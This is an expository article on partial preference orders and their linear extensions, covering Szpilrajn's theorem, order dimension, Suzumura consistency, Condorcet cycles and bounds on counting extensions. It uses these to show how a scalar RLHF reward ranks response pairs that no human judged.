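# Linear extensions of a partial preference order and the cost of choosing one total ranking for a scalar reward

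## What is a partial preference order, and where does one come from?

A partial order is a ranking that may leave some pairs of items unranked. A linear extension is a complete ranking of the same items that keeps every comparison in the partial order and decides the pairs left open. Economists and voting theorists use both notions to describe people or committees with no settled view about some of their alternatives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better, and those judgements rarely cover every pair. The usual method turns them into a scalar reward, a function that gives each response one number and serves as the training target. Any two numbers can be compared, so the reward compares every pair of responses, including pairs that nobody judged.

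### Definitions, on five responses

Suppose that, from judgements of five responses to the same prompt (a, b, c, d and e), we know only that a ≻ b and c ≻ d ≻ e, where ≻ means "is better than". Four of the ten possible pairs are then ranked: a over b, c over d, d over e, and c over e, which follows from the previous two. The other six pairs, which match a or b with c, d or e, are unranked. The two responses in an unranked pair are called incomparable, written a ∥ c for a and c.

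A relation like this one is a strict partial order if no option is better than itself and if, whenever x ≻ y and y ≻ z, x ≻ z (transitivity). These conditions rule out cycles, since a ≻ b and b ≻ a would give a ≻ a. A total order is a strict partial order that also ranks every pair of different options. The ranking a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e is a total order and a linear extension of the example, because it keeps all four established rankings. So is c ≻ a ≻ d ≻ b ≻ e, which interleaves the two groups. The ranking b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e is total but is not a linear extension, because it reverses a and b.

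A chain is a set of options in which every pair is ranked, such as {c, d, e}. An antichain is a set in which no pair is ranked, such as {a, d}. No antichain in the example has more than two members, since any three of the five responses include two from the same group. An option is maximal if no other option is better than it. Both a and c are maximal here, but neither is best, because a best option must be better than all the others and a ∥ c.

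Incomparability is different from indifference, the judgement that two options are equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes them using a single relation, "at least as good as". If the relation holds in only one direction, there is a strict preference. If it holds in both, there is indifference, and if it holds in neither, the pair is incomparable. Completeness is the assumption that no pair is incomparable. A complete and transitive relation is a ranking that allows ties, for instance c first, a and d tied for second, then b, then e.

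Unlike tied options, incomparable options cannot always replace each other in comparisons. In the running example, a is incomparable to both c and d. If a tied with both, c and d would have to tie with each other, which contradicts c ≻ d. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three computer programs and three tests. The first program passes tests one and two, the second passes only test three, and the third passes only test one. The first program therefore improves on the third, while the second is incomparable to both. Recording the incomparable pairs as ties would force the first and third programs to tie as well, losing an improvement that the tests had verified.

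### How a pair stays open

The simplest reason a preference order is partial is that nobody was asked to make the missing comparisons. Human labels cost money, and n responses make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 pairs for eight responses and 4,950 for a hundred. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, reports that almost everyone trains on pairs with one response marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". A prompt with one such pair provides one comparison and leaves every other possible response unranked. Often the missing comparisons do no harm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who must pick one of five objects and knows that she prefers the first to each of the others doesn't need to rank the remaining four.

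Asking a judge does not always produce a ranking either, because the judge may be unable to compare the alternatives. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi et al., 2026) lists four things an expert can report about two alternatives: the first is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or none of these holds. Common labelling forms omit the fourth option, so a judge without a view must choose one of the others. Lambert describes a five-point scale whose midpoint is a tie, and an eight-point scale from the early work on Anthropic's Claude models that has no midpoint, so the judge must favour one alternative.

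Asking people the same question twice gives some idea of how often that happens. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of what people want from a language model that remembers things about them, had participants repeat 75 comparisons. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0 percent of cases. The figure was 73.9 percent when they had first called one response much better and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small (the last figure works out to 17 of 29), but the researchers took the result seriously enough to test their models only on the "much better" judgements.

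Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, connect such results to an old finding in survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart gave essentially random answers on several issues. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. The respondent has no opinion but supplies one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues expect judgements to be stable when one response is clearly better, but they worry about value-laden questions. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts.

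Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, grant that random variation in people's answers would not alone refute completeness, since people could have a complete ranking and report it inconsistently. Their evidence is that answers change in a predictable direction when nothing relevant has changed. In one experiment they cite, subjects considered two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48 percent took the full clean-up. Another 170 people instead supplied a missing figure that would make two programmes equally good, and their answers implied a preference for the full clean-up in only 12 percent of cases. These were different people, so the gap does not show that any one of them changed their mind, but it does show that the form of the question can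 determine the result of a comparison that ought not to depend on it. Cailloux and Destercke allow that a researcher can preserve completeness by studying only one form of question, though the resulting ranking then depends partly on the form chosen.

A judge may also understand a comparison fully and still find that the criteria conflict. Pareto dominance is the standard rule for comparing options on several criteria without weighing them: one option beats another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The three programs above follow this rule, as does the driving example of Drago and colleagues, in which one trajectory is faster, the other is safer, and neither dominates. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports explicit conflicts in nearly 30 percent of the samples in UltraFeedback, a widely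 used preference dataset that judges separate aspects of each response separately. Because the paper attributes these conflicts mostly to poor data and only secondarily to real trade-offs between the aspects, the 30 percent figure does not estimate how often two responses are truly incomparable.

The fourth source is disagreement among judges. Suppose one judge ranks the five responses a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e and another ranks them c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ a ≻ b. Both rankings are complete, but they agree on exactly four pairs, which are the running example. Keeping only the pairs on which all judges agree is Pareto dominance again, with judges in place of criteria. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023), a paper in economic theory, calls it prudent to model a committee or a family as a unit with incomplete preferences. Majority voting would leave fewer pairs open, but with three or more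 judges the majority can prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, which is not even a partial order.

RLHF usually discards disagreement between annotators. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), the standard procedure pools their judgements and fits one reward to them. This implicitly assumes, as *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes it, that different people's answers are noisy readings of a single true preference. Yet two annotators with coherent preferences can disagree because they weigh safety against helpfulness differently or set different thresholds for what is acceptable.

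### Missing knowledge and real incomparability

Whether more labels would help depends on why the pair is unranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts incomplete preferences by how they might be completed. Some have exactly one completion, usually because the person lacks knowledge or has not thought the matter through, so there is a ranking to find. Some have several possible completions, and nothing yet determines which will result. Others have none, because the advantages on each side cannot be put on a common scale. The entry's example is a choice between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. Gray's lecture slides, *Optimization and Maximization*, summarise a related distinction by the economist Amartya Sen. Incompleteness is tentative when the person has not yet definitively compared the two options, and assertive when the person denies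 that they are comparable.

If nobody has been asked to compare two options, we don't yet know how they compare. A label for that pair may give the answer or reveal a conflict.

If each of two programs passes a test that the other fails, they remain incomparable however many tests the developer adds. A new test can also make two ranked programs incomparable, if the lower-ranked one passes it and the higher-ranked one fails it. To rank incomparable programs, the developer must decide how much each test matters, and the test results do not determine that.

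When judges disagree, extra labels measure the split more precisely. If 60 percent of a population prefers a to c, a thousand labels will put the share close to 60 percent, and the other 40 percent will still prefer c. In practice, though, some disagreement may arise because annotators interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If these annotators share the same values, clearer instructions would resolve the disagreement, but a larger sample would not. Asking the same annotators again would not expose the problem, since each may be perfectly consistent.

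When a judge cannot say which of two alternatives is better, the reason is hard to identify. Drago and colleagues describe two kinds of cause. The first is incomplete data, an ambiguous request or some irrationality in the expert. The second is a conflict that the expert sees in the alternatives themselves. They note that practical methods do not separate the two. A list of chosen and rejected responses does not record why a comparison is missing.

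### From comparisons to a scalar reward

People often have to choose without the missing judgements, a problem Sen (1997) called "decisional inescapability" in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*. A developer who wants a trained model faces this problem and can use RLHF to proceed in three steps.

First, annotators see two responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. Second, the developer fits a reward model, usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number r. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

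P(x ≻ y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

Here P(x ≻ y) is the probability that a judge prefers x to y, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which converts the difference between their scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if x scores one point higher than y, and to 88 percent if x scores two points higher. Fitting adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. For each labelled pair, the training loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen response's score increases relative to the rejected one's.

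In the third step the developer trains the policy, meaning the language model itself, to write responses that score highly. An unchecked search for high scores could carry the policy far from sensible text, so the objective includes a penalty for leaving a fixed reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses, π, has moved from the reference model's, π_ref. The constant β controls how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

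Only the first step involves anyone's judgement of the responses, but the second step ranks the open pairs as well. Suppose the fitted scores for the running example are 2.0 for a, 0.5 for b, 1.4 for c, 1.1 for d and −0.3 for e. These scores preserve all four established rankings, but they also put the five responses in a single order, a ≻ c ≻ d ≻ b ≻ e, which decides the six open pairs. By the formula, a judge would prefer a to c about 65 percent of the time, even though no judge compared them and no chain of comparisons connects them. Giving open pairs equal scores doesn't work either, because a would need the same score as both c and d, and c is ranked above d.

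Trained reward models also separate responses that people consider similar in quality. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of open-ended questions with many acceptable answers, found that reward models gave such responses diverging scores and agreed significantly less with human ratings on them. These cases are closer to indifference than to incomparability, so a scalar could in principle represent them correctly with equal scores. A scalar cannot represent the six open pairs in the example, because any five numbers that keep c ≻ d ≻ e also place a relative to c, d and e.

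## Why can every partial order be extended to a total order?

The five scores at the end of the previous section completed four known rankings without reversing any of them. Every partial order has such a completion, called a linear extension, however many options it covers and however few of them it ranks. Edward Szpilrajn, who later took the name Marczewski, published the first proof of this theorem in *Sur l'extension de l'ordre partiel* (1930). He credited Stefan Banach, Kazimierz Kuratowski and Alfred Tarski with earlier unpublished proofs.

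### The finite case

A finite partial order always has a maximal option, meaning one that no other option beats. We can find one by starting at any option and moving to a better option as long as one exists. By transitivity, each new option is better than all the earlier ones, so the search can never return to an earlier option, since that option would then be better than itself. Because there are finitely many options, the search must stop, and it can stop only at a maximal option.

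We can build a linear extension by removing a maximal option and putting it at the top of a list. The remaining options still form a partial order, so they also have a maximal option, which goes next on the list. We repeat this until no options remain. The list respects every known ranking because if x ≻ y, then y cannot be maximal until x has been removed, so x is listed before y.

On the running example, where a ≻ b and c ≻ d ≻ e, one run of the procedure goes as follows.

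| Step | Maximal options | Option removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, c | c |
| 2 | a, d | a |
| 3 | b, d | d |
| 4 | b, e | b |
| 5 | e | e |

The result is c ≻ a ≻ d ≻ b ≻ e. At four of the five steps there were two candidates, and different choices would have produced different extensions. Every extension of a finite partial order comes from some run of the procedure, since the top option of an extension must be maximal, the next one must be maximal among the rest, and so on. Chan and Pak (2023), in *Linear Extensions of Finite Posets*, use the same removal process, starting from the bottom, in a formula for counting extensions.

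Programmers call this procedure topological sorting. Standard algorithms run in time proportional to the number of options plus the number of recorded comparisons, so finding one extension is fast even for a large dataset.

### The general case

Removing maximal options does not work for every infinite set. If the options are the whole numbers and larger is better, no option is maximal, so the procedure cannot start. The standard proof instead ranks one incomparable pair at a time.

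Suppose x ∥ y and we want x above y. Transitivity then forces further rankings, because anything better than x must now beat y and everything below y. Write u ⪰ x if u ≻ x or u is x itself. The enlarged relation ≻′ is:

u ≻′ v if u ≻ v already, or if u ⪰ x and y ⪰ v.

We have to check that ≻′ is still a strict partial order, and in particular that no option is now better than itself. If a new ranking put u above u, then u ⪰ x and y ⪰ u, so y ⪰ x. This cannot happen, because x and y are different options and neither was above the other.

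To show that ≻′ is transitive, suppose u ≻′ v and v ≻′ w. If both rankings are old, then u ≻ w already holds, so u ≻′ w. If u ≻ v is old and v ≻′ w is new, then u ≻ v ⪰ x and y ⪰ w, so u ≻′ w. A similar argument works if the first ranking is new and the second is old. If both were new, then y ⪰ v and v ⪰ x, so y ⪰ x, which is impossible.

In the running example, ranking b above d also puts b above e, a above d and a above e. This decision settles four of the six open pairs and leaves only {a, c} and {b, c} open.

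With finitely many options, repeating this construction eventually makes every pair comparable. For infinite sets, the standard proof, which *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) outlines, uses Zorn's lemma. By this lemma, a partially ordered collection has a maximal member if every chain in it has an upper bound in the collection.

Here the collection consists of all partial orders on the given options that extend the original one. One partial order is above another if it contains all of the other's rankings and some more. A chain is then a nested family of partial orders, and its upper bound is the union of the family, which contains every ranking found in any member. The union is transitive because if x ≻ y comes from one member and y ≻ z from another, the larger of the two contains both rankings and therefore x ≻ z. No member ranks an option above itself, so the union doesn't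 either.

Zorn's lemma therefore gives a maximal extension, one that cannot be enlarged. It must be total, because if it left any pair incomparable, the one-pair construction would enlarge it.

Extending a partial order on a language model's possible responses doesn't require Zorn's lemma. A response is a finite string over a finite vocabulary, so we can list all responses by length and then alphabetically, and use that list to make a list of all pairs. We go down the list of pairs, and whenever the order doesn't yet rank a pair, we apply the one-pair construction with the earlier-listed response on top. We reach each pair after finitely many steps, so the union of the orders from all the stages is a total order. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* uses a sequential process of this kind to build its extensions in suitably countable cases without the axiom of choice.

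### How much of the axiom of choice the theorem needs

According to the axiom of choice, every collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each set. Zorn's lemma is equivalent to this axiom, given the other standard axioms of set theory (the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms). Boudaoud (2016) notes in *A nonstandard proof for Szpilrajn's theorem* that neither the one-pair construction nor the finite case depends on the axiom of choice.

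The infinite case needs only something weaker than the full axiom of choice. It follows from the finite case by the compactness theorem of first-order logic, which states that a set of conditions has a model whenever each finite subset has one. The conditions here are that the new relation keeps all the given rankings and is a total order. Any finite subset of them mentions only finitely many options, and the finite procedure provides a suitable order for those. *Logical compactness and constraint satisfaction problems* (Rorabaugh, Tardif and Wehlau, 2016) describes the compactness theorem as equivalent to the ultrafilter axiom, which follows from the axiom of choice but cannot be proved from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms. Szpilrajn's theorem is weaker still, since Ulrich Felgner and John Truss showed in 1999 that it does not imply the ultrafilter axiom.

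Any proof of Szpilrajn's theorem still needs some form of choice. Given any family of non-overlapping finite sets, we can treat all their members as mutually incomparable. A linear extension then ranks every member, and picking the top-ranked member of each set gives a choice function for the family. Szpilrajn's theorem therefore implies the axiom of choice for finite sets, which the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms cannot prove either. The theorem is also stronger than the claim that every set has a total order. *A note on ded κ and the part-whole principle* (2026) cites a result of Adrian Mathias that adding this claim to the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms is not enough to derive the theorem.

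These foundational questions don't affect preference data in practice. Datasets are finite and the set of possible texts is countable, so a developer can always construct an extension explicitly.

### Every open pair can go either way

If x ∥ y, the one-pair construction lets us put either x above y or y above x, and then extend the result to a total order. Dushnik and Miller (1941), in *Partially Ordered Sets*, state the theorem in this stronger form, where for any two incomparable elements, some linear extension ranks the first higher and another ranks the second higher.

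Every partial order is the intersection of its linear extensions, meaning that it contains exactly the rankings they all share. If x ≻ y in the partial order, every extension also ranks x above y, by definition. If x and y are incomparable (x ∥ y), one extension ranks x above y and another ranks y above x, so the intersection leaves the pair unranked.

This limits what anyone can infer from preference labels. Suppose a developer claims that the four judgements in the running example favour a over c, if only slightly. Some extension respects all four judgements and puts c above a, so the claim needs a premise from outside the partial order. The developer may have a good one, such as knowledge of the subject matter or a reason to think that similar responses deserve similar scores.

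The full set of extensions contains the same information as the partial order, since we can recover the partial order by intersecting them. A single extension contains less, because different partial orders can share it. The ranking a ≻ c ≻ d ≻ b ≻ e extends the running example, but it also extends the order whose only known comparison is a ≻ e, and the order with no comparisons. Someone who receives only the ranking cannot tell which of its ten pairwise comparisons came from a judge.

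Any single open pair can be ordered either way, but that choice can restrict how the other pairs are ordered. Six open pairs have 64 possible combinations of orderings, and transitivity rules out most of them. For example, if d goes above a, then c must also go above a.

### Order dimension

A few well-chosen extensions usually have the same intersection as the full set. Dushnik and Miller defined the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of linear orders whose intersection is that partial order. A total order has dimension one. The running example has dimension two, because it is the intersection of the two judges' rankings from the previous section, a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e and c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ a ≻ b.

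The word "dimension" is apt because these linear orders behave like coordinates. Felsner, Mustață and Pergel (2015), in *The Complexity of the Partial Order Dimension Problem*, prove that a finite partial order is the intersection of t linear orders exactly when we can give each option t numbers so that one option is better than another if and only if it Pareto-dominates it. In one direction the proof just uses each option's position in each ranking as its number. For the running example, with 5 for the top position, it gives these coordinates:

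| Response | Position in a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e | Position in c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ a ≻ b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 2 |
| b | 4 | 1 |
| c | 3 | 5 |
| d | 2 | 4 |
| e | 1 | 3 |

Response a is higher than b in both columns, but higher than c in only one column and lower in the other. Two numbers per response can therefore record the four known rankings while leaving the other six pairs unranked, which a single number per response cannot do.

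Dushnik and Miller also showed that an order has dimension two or less exactly when each open pair can be given a direction so that these directions alone form a partial order. Adding the directions to the original order then produces one linear extension, adding their reversals produces another, and the two have only the original rankings in common. In the running example, we can direct all six open pairs from {a, b} towards {c, d, e}. These directions are already transitive, so the order passes the test, and the two resulting extensions are the ones in the table.

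Other partial orders need more coordinates. A version of Dushnik and Miller's example has three strong responses g₁, g₂ and g₃ and three weak ones p₁, p₂ and p₃. Each strong response is better than the two weak ones with a different number, and all other pairs are open. Suppose an extension put p₁ above g₁ and p₂ above g₂. Since g₁ ≻ p₂ and g₂ ≻ p₁, we would have p₁ ≻ g₁ ≻ p₂ ≻ g₂ ≻ p₁, a cycle. An extension can therefore place the weak response above the strong one in at most one same-numbered pair, so we need at least three extensions to show that all three of these pairs are open, and three are enough. The same construction with n responses of each kind has dimension n, so no fixed number of coordinates is enough for all partial orders.

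Computing the dimension is hard in general. Efficient algorithms can tell whether it is at most two, but Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that deciding whether it is at most k is NP-complete for every fixed k ≥ 3. A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly and a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for every other problem with quickly checkable solutions. Nobody has found such a method. Felsner and colleagues settled a remaining case by proving that deciding whether the dimension is at most three is NP-complete even for partial orders in which no chain has more than two members. They also report that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the dimension of an order on n elements to within a factor of n^(1−ε), for any ε > 0.

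These are worst-case results, and in practice the origin of the data often gives an upper bound on the dimension. If a partial order consists of the pairs on which k judges with complete rankings all agree, its dimension is at most k, because it is the intersection of their rankings. Finding the smallest set of criteria that would explain the data is difficult when only the comparisons are available. Drago and colleagues, whose method learns several rewards at once from comparisons that may include "incomparable", avoid this difficulty by assuming that the developer knows the number of objectives in advance.

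### When no extension exists

Szpilrajn's theorem applies to partial orders, and a set of labels may not be one. If the labels are only missing rankings that follow from others, we can add them, as we did with c ≻ e. But adding rankings can't fix a cycle. If the labels are c ≻ d, d ≻ e and e ≻ c, any ranking that keeps the first two must reverse the third.

Lahiri (2002), in *A simple proof of Suzumura's extension theorem for finite domains with applications*, uses Szpilrajn's theorem to show that a set of strict comparisons can be extended to a total order if and only if it has no cycle. If there is no cycle, adding every comparison that follows by transitivity never places an option above itself, so the result is a strict partial order and Szpilrajn's theorem applies. For finite data, the removal procedure also tests for cycles. If options remain but none is maximal, each has a better one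 among those left, and following these comparisons upwards eventually leads round a cycle.

Labels that include ties must meet a stricter condition than having no cycle of strict comparisons. Suppose annotators report that c ≻ d and that a ties with both c and d. These reports contain only one strict comparison, so they have no such cycle. But no ranking fits them, even one that allows ties, because a cannot tie with both c and d when c ≻ d, as the previous section showed.

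The economist Kotaro Suzumura found the exact condition. Every report can be written using the relation "at least as good as", so that a tie is two statements, one in each direction, and a strict preference is a statement without its converse. The reports are Suzumura-consistent if no cycle of these statements contains a strict preference. The reports about a, c and d fail this condition because c is strictly better than d, d is at least as good as a, and a is at least as good as c.

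By Suzumura's theorem, a set of reports can be extended to a complete ranking with ties that keeps every strict preference strict if and only if the reports are consistent in this sense. To construct the ranking from consistent reports, we first add every statement that follows by transitivity. Consistency guarantees that none of these turns a strict preference into a tie. We then group together all options that tie with one another. The groups form a partial order, which has a linear extension by Szpilrajn's theorem, and that extension ranks the groups.

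A group of judges can have cyclic majority preferences even when each judge is consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) begins with the classic example, the Condorcet paradox. One third of a population ranks three responses y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃, another third y₂ ≻ y₃ ≻ y₁, and the remaining third y₃ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂. Two thirds then prefer y₁ to y₂, two thirds y₂ to y₃, and two thirds y₃ to y₁.

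Liu and colleagues ask when a reward can match majority preferences, meaning that r(y) > r(y′) whenever more than half of the judges prefer y to y′. They place no other restriction on the reward, so their answer does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model. If no pair splits the judges exactly in half, a matching reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

If majority preferences contain a cycle, they contain a cycle of three. Suppose the shortest cycle has more than three members, starting y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃. The majority must have a preference between y₁ and y₃. If it prefers y₃, these three responses form a shorter cycle. If it prefers y₁, skipping y₂ gives a shorter cycle. Both cases contradict the assumption that the original cycle was the shortest. Majority preferences therefore have no cycles exactly when they are transitive, and a reward can match them only in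 that case.

If there are no ties, the majority prefers one option in every pair, so incompleteness is not the obstacle here and there are no missing comparisons for an extension to add. If the majority's preferences are also transitive, they are already a total order, and the reward has only one ranking to represent.

In a simulation with three responses, Liu and colleagues found that about 6 percent of the possible ways of dividing a population among the six rankings produce such a cycle. For larger sets, they prove that if at least three judges each draw a ranking at random from all possible rankings, the probability of a cycle somewhere among n responses is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. A similar bound holds in a model where some responses are better than others. Each response has a positive weight within fixed limits, and each judge builds a ranking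 from the top down, picking the next response with probability proportional to its weight. They conclude that reward-based training will, with high probability, fail to represent human preferences.

That conclusion depends on the number of responses increasing while the number of judges on the panel stays fixed. In the weighted model, the share of the whole population that prefers x to y is the weight of x divided by the sum of the two weights. A majority of the population therefore prefers whichever response has the larger weight, so its majority preferences cannot form a cycle. The cycles come from the panel, and for a fixed set of responses with different weights, a larger panel makes them rarer. The bound also counts a cycle among three mediocre responses that no trained model would produce. So the theorem about transitivity holds, but the probability that a cycle matters for a particular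 prompt is an empirical question.

Requiring unanimity avoids the problem because the resulting relation is an intersection of total orders, which is always a partial order and so has a total extension. In the Condorcet example, unanimity leaves all three pairs unranked.

### From rankings to scores

A scalar reward consists of numbers, so a total order is of use to RLHF only if numbers can represent it. For a finite set we can give the bottom option 1, the next one 2, and so on upwards. For an infinite set there may be no bottom option to start from, but a different method works whenever we can list the options as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. Give x₁ a weight of 1/2, x₂ a weight of 1/4, x₃ a weight of 1/8, halving each time, and define

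r(x) = the sum of the weights of all options that x beats.

The weights add up to at most 1, so every score is finite. If x ≻ y, then x ranks above y and everything that y ranks above, so r(x) > r(y). All possible texts can be put on such a list, so every total order on a model's responses can be represented by a numerical score.

The scores preserve only the order. If we list the five responses alphabetically, the ranking a ≻ c ≻ d ≻ b ≻ e has scores of 15/32, 11/32, 9/32, 1/32 and 0. The gap between d and b is four times the gap between c and d, but only because b comes early in the alphabet. Listing the responses in a different order would change the gaps but not the ranking.

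For uncountable sets, a score may not exist. Gerard Debreu gave the standard counterexample in 1954. Each option is a pair of real numbers (s, h), which could represent degrees of safety and helpfulness, and the options are ranked lexicographically. The option with the higher s always ranks higher, and h matters only when the values of s are equal. This ranking is a total order that extends Pareto dominance on the plane.

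Suppose a function r represented this order. For each real number s, the option (s, 1) beats (s, 0), so the interval between r(s, 0) and r(s, 1) contains a rational number. If s is greater than t, then (s, 0) beats (t, 1), so the interval for s lies entirely above the interval for t. Each real number s would therefore have a different rational number in its interval. There are uncountably many real numbers but only countably many rational ones, so r cannot exist.

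The lexicographic order is not continuous. Continuity means, roughly, that a preference does not reverse in the limit. In the lexicographic order, (1.1, 0), (1.01, 0) and (1.001, 0) all beat (1, 1), but the point they approach, (1, 0), loses to it. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) summarises Debreu's result that any complete, transitive and continuous preference relation has a continuous utility function. The result applies to well-behaved spaces of options, such as the plane.

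Despite the counterexample, a reward model can put safety first, because a lexicographic rule over countably many texts has a score, like any other total order on them. But no single scoring formula in s and h follows the rule exactly for all real values of both. Pareto dominance doesn't have this problem. The sum s + h gives every dominating option a higher score, although it ties some options that the partial order leaves unranked, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1).

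### Which extension?

So for any consistent set of comparisons between texts, at least one total order preserves them all, and at least one reward function represents that order. Neither Szpilrajn's theorem nor its proof gives a reason to prefer one such order to another. The one-pair construction works whichever option is ranked higher, and Zorn's lemma guarantees that a maximal extension exists without identifying one.

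*Linear extensions of partial orders and Reverse Mathematics* (2012) notes that the theorem naturally raises the question of which properties of a partial order are preserved by some or all of its extensions. One such property that matters when training a model to seek high scores is that the top option in an extension is always a maximal option of the partial order. For a finite set, however, any maximal option can be on top, since the removal procedure can start with any of them.

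A program that carries out the procedure needs a rule for choosing among several maximal responses, and the rule may have nothing to do with quality. If it always removes the maximal response whose label comes first in the alphabet, it returns a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ≻ e on the running example. If it always removes the one whose label comes last, it returns c ≻ d ≻ e ≻ a ≻ b. Both rankings keep all four judgements, but they put all six open pairs in opposite orders.

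## How many total orders extend a given partial order?

The two alphabetical rules at the end of the previous section produced two of the running example's ten linear extensions. A chain has only one extension, because it already ranks every pair. An antichain of n options rules out no ranking, so it has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 extensions, which is 120 for five options. Every other partial order on n options has strictly between 1 and n! extensions. We write e(P) for the number of extensions of a partial order P.

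An extension of the running example interleaves a ≻ b with c ≻ d ≻ e and keeps the order within each chain. The positions of a and b determine the ranking, and there are 5!/(2!3!) = 10 ways to choose two positions out of five. The ten extensions, each written from best to worst, are abcde, acbde, acdbe, acdeb, cabde, cadbe, cadeb, cdabe, cdaeb and cdeab.

The removal procedure gives another way to count linear extensions, since e(P) is the sum of e(P without m) over all maximal options m. In the example, removing a leaves b and a chain of three, which can be interleaved in four ways. Removing c leaves two chains of two, which can be interleaved in six ways.

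The number of ranked pairs does not determine e(P). Suppose a judge had only picked c as the best of the five responses. That label also ranks four pairs, but the other four responses can go in any order, so it has 4! = 24 extensions. According to a theorem of Peter Fishburn and William Trotter, which Chan and Pak include in their survey, the partial orders with the most extensions for a given number of options and ranked pairs are always semiorders. In a semiorder, we can give each option a number so that one option beats another exactly when its number is higher by more than a fixed margin. The best-of-five label is a semiorder, with c at 2, the others at 0 and a margin of 1. The running example is not a semiorder, because if a exceeded b and c exceeded d by more than the margin, then either a would exceed d or c would exceed b by more than the margin, and both of those pairs are open.

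### Bounds on the count

No known method computes e(P) quickly in general, but simple features of a partial order limit how large or small it can be. The table applies six bounds from Chan and Pak's survey to the running example, where the true count is 10.

| Feature of the partial order | Bound on e(P) | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Division into chains of sizes c₁, c₂, … | at most n!/(c₁! c₂! …) | at most 10 |
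| Width w, the size of the largest antichain | at most wⁿ | at most 32 |
| Number k of open pairs | at most 2ᵏ | at most 64 |
| Open pairs, and the number t of certain triples | at least 2ᵏ(3/4)ᵗ | at least 4.8 |
| Division into antichains of sizes a₁, a₂, … | at least a₁! a₂! … | at least 4 |
| Number β(x) of options at or above each x | at least n! divided by the product of all β(x) | at least 10 |

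The chain bound counts the ways to interleave the chains, ignoring any rankings between them. It is exact here because the data contain no rankings across the two groups. The width bound comes from the removal procedure. The maximal options at each step form an antichain, so there are at most w to choose from, and n steps allow at most wⁿ runs. Only one option remains at the last step, so the bound for the example falls from 32 to 16.

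The bound of 64 counts every combination of directions for the six open pairs, including those that violate transitivity. The fourth bound corrects for this by multiplying by 3/4 for each triple in which all three options are mutually open, or in which one option is open against both members of a ranked pair. In both kinds of triple, transitivity rules out a quarter of the combinations of directions for the open pairs. The example has nine such triples, all of the second kind, and 64 × (3/4)⁹ is about 4.8, so there must be at least five extensions.

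For the antichain bound, we can divide the example into {a, c}, {b, d} and {e}. Listing these layers in turn, with each layer in any order, always gives an extension, and there are 2! × 2! × 1! = 4 such lists. Ivan Bochkov and Fedor Petrov proved that the bound holds for every division into antichains, including those we cannot list one set at a time. For instance, if we divide the example into {a, e}, {b, c} and {d}, a must come before b and c before e, so neither of the first two sets can come entirely before the other.

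Anders Björner and Michelle Wachs found the last bound in the table. In a random ranking of all n options, the chance that x comes below everything that should be above it is 1/β(x). These events are independent or make each other more likely, so the chance that they all occur, which is e(P)/n!, is at least the product of their separate chances. In the example, the values of β for a, b, c, d and e are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3. Their product is 12, so the bound is 120/12 = 10. The bound is exact here because the events are independent for separate chains. They are also independent for any partial order whose ranked pairs form a suitable set of branching trees.

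### What a completion adds, in bits

The logarithm of e(P) measures how much information is added by choosing one total ranking. Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question with two equally likely answers. A full ranking of five responses contains log₂ 120 = 6.9 bits. The four known rankings reduce the 120 possibilities to 10, which supplies 3.6 bits. Choosing one of the ten extensions supplies the remaining log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, so almost half of the information in the finished ranking did not come from a judge.

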